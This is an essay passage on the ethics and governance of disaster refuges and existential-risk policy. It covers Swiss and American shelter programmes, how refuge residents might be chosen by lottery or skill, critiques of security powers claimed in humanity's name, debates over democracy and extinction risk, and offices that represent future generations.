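In a 2015 article in the journal *Futures*, Beckstead considered stocking shelters with food, tools and trained people, and keeping some shelters permanently occupied so that people would already be inside when a disaster struck. He was fairly cautious about the benefits, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and government bunkers already provide some protection, and in many disasters either enough people would survive without new refuges or the refuges would fail. In the same issue, Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra proposed refuges that could keep people alive without help from the Earth's surface. These could be underground, underwater or, at much greater expense, in space.

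Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people would raise humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that 100 billion more people would live if humanity recovered. The refuge would save one in eight million of the people alive when the catastrophe came, but it would add ten billion future lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley were therefore right to class refuges as goods for future people, and a government would mislead voters if it told them that such a refuge would protect them.

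People outside the refuge could say that the planners had abandoned them. If the refuge takes nothing from them, their complaint isn't a good reason to let everyone die. But the money could have gone to prevention or food stores, and the planners need to explain why it didn't. Someone can favour refuges without giving up on everyone else. Baum's co-author Denkenberger, for example, also helped to found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which employs most of the researchers behind the estimates for resilient foods.

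A more worrying possibility is that powerful people who have a means of escape will neglect prevention. Suppose a minister has a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade. A treaty that halves the chance of a catastrophe lowers her own risk by half a percentage point. If she has a place in a bunker that would save her half the time, the treaty lowers her risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The bunker therefore halves her selfish reason to support the treaty, while voters without a place in one have as much reason to support it as before.

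There is little direct evidence that people with a place in a refuge care less about preventing disasters. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told the *New Yorker* in 2017 that he thought more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of hideaway, but that was a guess, and it doesn't show that they cared less about prevention. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had bunkers, and in 1963 they agreed to a treaty limiting nuclear tests. People also care about relatives and friends who would be left outside. Still, a refuge could easily guard against the danger by refusing reserved places to those who pay for it or control spending on prevention. A few officials may need protection so that the government can keep working in an emergency, but they can use an ordinary bunker, separate from any refuge meant for repopulating the Earth.

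### Swiss and American shelters

Switzerland has come closest to giving everyone a shelter place. Since the 1960s its laws have aimed to provide one near home for every resident, citizen or not. The country has about nine million places, roughly one per resident. Developers have to build shelters or pay into a fund for public ones, and local authorities decide who goes where, so the owner of a private shelter may have to let neighbours in. Some areas, such as Geneva, have had too few places.

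The United States was much less generous. In 1961 the Kennedy administration began marking fallout shelters in existing buildings and encouraged families to build their own, but Congress never paid for a full national system. Families with a garden and some savings could dig a shelter, but those in rented flats had to hope for space in a public basement. By then the government was finishing a secret bunker for Congress, with beds for about 1,100 people, beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The public didn't learn of it until 1992. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly returned his pass for another government bunker when he found that his wife couldn't come.

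The Swiss system is plainly fairer, but it has a narrower purpose than a refuge. Its shelters are meant for days or weeks of bombing or fallout and would not save people from ten years of failed harvests. The system would also be hard to copy worldwide. Even at $1,000 a place, shelters for 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, twenty times as much as Shulman and Thornley's whole programme. Other governments could copy the Swiss allocation rules for much less, and require anyone who takes public money for a shelter to accept the people the authorities send.

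Without such a condition, public money for private bunkers mostly helps those who can already afford them. Suppose a government pays half the cost of any shelter. A family that can spend $50,000 gets another $50,000 from taxpayers, and a family with no savings gets nothing. In Kansas, a developer bought a federally built nuclear missile silo and turned it into luxury flats costing up to several million dollars each. A government that sells such a site could at least reserve some places for a public lottery.

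### Who gets in

During the American shelter programme, a Jesuit priest named L. C. McHugh wrote that a man could use force to keep his neighbours out of the family shelter. Many readers were appalled, but the government had no better rule. Planners of a refuge for humanity have four obvious options: admitting people by price, skill, region or lottery.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed letting people trade tickets to a refuge, because the price would show how likely traders thought a disaster was. That information might be useful, but the tickets would end up with the rich. Traders could get much the same information from tickets that pay money if a smaller disaster happens.

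Planners who select refuge residents for their ability to rebuild are likely to pick the wrong skills. Hanson also suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who already know how to live without industry, instead of the surgeons and engineers most people would think of first. Selection committees tend to judge character and status as well. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee choosing which kidney patients would receive dialysis considered income, education and churchgoing, and critics later remarked that such a committee would have rejected Thoreau. Congress solved the problem in 1972 by paying for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. No government can offer nearly everyone a place in a refuge, but it can make training that widely available.

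Organisers could draw people by lot first and train them afterwards. If they drew 100 of the world's doctors, very few would come from Africa, which has about a fifth of the world's people but only a small share of its doctors. If they drew 100 willing people from the world's general population and paid for their several years of medical training, about 20 would be African. Organisers would have to accept some delay and draw more people than they needed, because some might not finish the training. If a refuge needed an expert immediately, they could draw from people who were already qualified.

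A lottery without regional shares could, by chance, leave out whole peoples and their languages. Reserving places for each region in proportion to its population would prevent this and give everyone about the same chance of a place. Nobody knows how large the refuge has to be. Anthropologists' estimates of the population needed on a multigenerational starship range from under 200 to over 10,000. A small refuge would tempt planners to admit only young, fertile and healthy people. They could reduce that temptation by storing frozen embryos or sperm, and by designing the site so that older and disabled residents could work there.

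If a refuge were permanently occupied, its organisers would have to worry less about the rich buying places and more about treating the crew decently. Suppose people live there in three-month shifts, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent per decade. Only about one shift in 4,000 would coincide with a catastrophe. During the rest, a place in the refuge would be a lonely job underground, and the people most likely to apply would be those who needed the money.

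### Security in humanity's name

Refuges are a fairly mild use of power compared with some other proposals. In 2019 Bostrom described a world in which a small group could cheaply build a weapon that destroys civilisation. He argued that to survive, humanity might need constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps with wearable cameras and microphones called "freedom tags", and a government or alliance strong enough to act anywhere. Cremer and Kemp think this argument could give aspiring dictators a perfect excuse. Bostrom's defenders can say that he was describing what would follow if such weapons became easy to make, and that he chose the Orwellian name as a warning. But his paper also lists policy implications, which a politician could quote without the conditions.

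In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry are suspicious of the word "humanity". They were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity's survival a goal of security policy, alongside the security of states and individuals. Hobson and Corry argue that calling something a security matter traditionally allows leaders to take exceptional measures against an urgent threat. Because existential risks may be distant and uncertain, those measures could spread to nearly everything and never end. Whoever decides what humanity is and how to protect it would gain enormous power, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

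This fear has some historical support. Cremer and Kemp note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. The powers may have done harm, but governments may also use them more when a response is already going badly.

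Sears could reply that national security leaves most of humanity unprotected, since a defence ministry has little reason to care about famine abroad. Hobson and Corry don't say how often appeals to humanity lead to abuse, and they admit that Sears's framework asks the right question about dangers that cross borders. The campaign against smallpox protected the whole world without a world government or permanent emergency powers. Hobson and Corry's warning is a good reason to limit what leaders may do in humanity's name, but not to stop cooperating.

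Emergency powers could expire after a fixed period unless representatives of the affected people renew them, and courts could stay open throughout. Cremer and Kemp would also put risk policies before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They think it very unlikely that an assembly would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of reaching other stars. An assembly drawn from one country might still move the danger abroad, but members can be drawn from the whole world. In 2021 organisers used a lottery based on where people live to choose 100 members for a Global Assembly on climate change, although it had no formal power and 100 people can't represent every group.

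### Trading votes for safety

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons question whether democracy is the safest way to make decisions about existential risk. They use John Rawls's original position, in which people behind a veil of ignorance choose principles of justice without even knowing which generation they belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that people in this position would also be very worried about extinction and would know that democracies have serious faults. Voters have little reason to study complicated risks, and politicians have strong reasons to think about the next election.

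Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to a bet on a series of horse races. A man who knows little about the horses sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be no healthier, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. People choosing fairly would likewise have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They could allow experiments with other systems, such as giving better-informed voters more influence or choosing lawmakers by lot, as long as citizens kept their other basic liberties. Porter and Gibbons stress that this reason against requiring democracy may not be decisive, and they leave others to weigh Rawls's main argument for equal votes, which is about self-respect.

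The comparison leaves out how governments have performed in the past. Schmidt and Barrett report that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and that the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments serve future generations found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Democracies also tend to be rich, which may explain part of the correlation. Porter and Gibbons answer that an untried system might do better than any that exists, which is true but would be equally true however well democracies had performed.

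Both sides also appeal to Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time, but if each voter's chance is 49 per cent, that figure falls to about 26 per cent. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters have even a 50 per cent chance of being right on questions about extinction. Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may not be much better on such hard questions, in which case a large and varied group might still do best.

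A more serious difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a political experiment has reduced the risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving the next thirty years even if the experiment does nothing. Porter and Gibbons accept that direct tests are impossible, and would judge political systems by whether they generally make informed, rational and far-sighted decisions. But somebody has to make that judgement, and people who had lost their votes would have little power to end an experiment that was failing them.

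Governments could get much of the benefit without taking that risk. A chamber of citizens chosen by lot could review long-term policy while everyone kept the right to vote for an elected parliament. The law creating the chamber could expire after ten years. Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies, so the two sides disagree less about practical reforms than about democracy itself.

### Offices for future generations

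No voting system includes people who will be born in 2300. In Kamijo's experiment, groups left more for later players when one member was assigned to speak for those players. A few countries have created public offices with a similar role.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The 2015 act that created the post requires public bodies to take account of the long term when they set goals. The commissioner can advise these bodies, review their work and publish recommendations, which they must take all reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner can't veto decisions or fine anyone. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway costing more than £1 billion, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. Her opposition may have helped, but the first minister also gave environmental and financial reasons.

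The same year, campaigners tried to use the act to stop a school from closing, and a judge refused to let the case go ahead, calling the act "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Wales's public auditors have found that the act has changed the way many public bodies plan, but progress is uneven and often slow. Nobody has shown that the act has reduced a global catastrophic risk, which would be a lot to expect of a country of three million people whose government doesn't control defence.

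Stronger offices have not lasted. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. It let the post lapse after one term, about five years later. Hungary set up an independent commissioner in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. Future people can't protest when politicians close an office that represents them. A fixed term and a guaranteed budget that parliament could change only after a long delay would give present voters time to object on their behalf.

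In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations. Governments promised to take account of people who do not yet exist, and to stop poverty and injustice from passing from one generation to the next. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it gives nobody the power to act for future people. It mentions a proposal for a UN special envoy and calls for a high-level meeting in 2028 to review progress, but there will be little to evaluate before then. Governments could make it more useful by agreeing to publish the effects of major risk policies on people born after 2100, and by letting an envoy comment before they decide.

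Any such representative has to guess what future people would want. Their basic interests, such as food, health and freedom from oppression, are fairly easy to predict, but it's much less clear whether they would want to settle other planets. A representative who stuck to basic interests would have a stronger claim to speak for future people.

### Testing a refuge programme

In a hypothetical plan, ten rich countries would spend $20 billion on four secret underground refuges, each for 1,000 people. They would choose surgeons, engineers and senior officials, mostly from their own populations.

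The first question is whose interests count. The sponsors claim to be serving future generations, but their choice of residents suggests that they are also protecting their own citizens. They should admit that a refuge does almost nothing for people alive today, and pay for cheap measures that help them. Research and pilot plants for resilient foods should come first. They were estimated to cost at most $300 million, which is 1.5 per cent of this budget.

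The sponsors then have to decide how much those interests count. They could justify almost any spending by multiplying a tiny chance of success by an enormous future population. They should publish the results for people alive today separately, along with the chance that the survivors would recover and the future population they assume. They should show how the case for the refuge changes if the chance of recovery is ten times smaller. If the refuge then looks much worse than a programme to prevent pandemics, they should build fewer sites or none.

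Almost everyone would remain outside the refuges, and people near the sites might lose land or water. The first crews would risk a fire or a failure in the air supply. The sponsors should compensate the neighbours, test each site with small volunteer crews who can leave at any time, and pay all crews enough that poverty isn't the main reason to join. They should draw the permanent crews by lot from willing people in every region, in proportion to population, and then train them. If all 8 billion people entered a draw for 4,000 places, each would have a one in two million chance. The draw would be fair, but it would offer people no real protection, and the sponsors shouldn't use it to sell the programme.

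Finally, ten governments have no right to choose humanity's survivors by themselves. An international body should set the admission rules in public, with advice from a worldwide citizens' assembly and from someone appointed to argue for future people. It could keep the exact locations secret for safety, but it should publish the rules, the costs and the names of anyone with a reserved place. If the sponsors refused to pay on these terms, a smaller programme that more countries could afford to join would be better than giving the sponsors places.

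The body would also have to plan for the refuge's reopening, because other people might have survived. A well-fed crew with seeds, medicine and perhaps weapons could easily dominate them. The charter should state that the refuge's supplies belong to all survivors and that the crew has no right to govern anyone else. Nobody could enforce the charter after a catastrophe, so the organisers would have to choose supplies that are easy to share, keep weapons out, and train every crew to expect other survivors.
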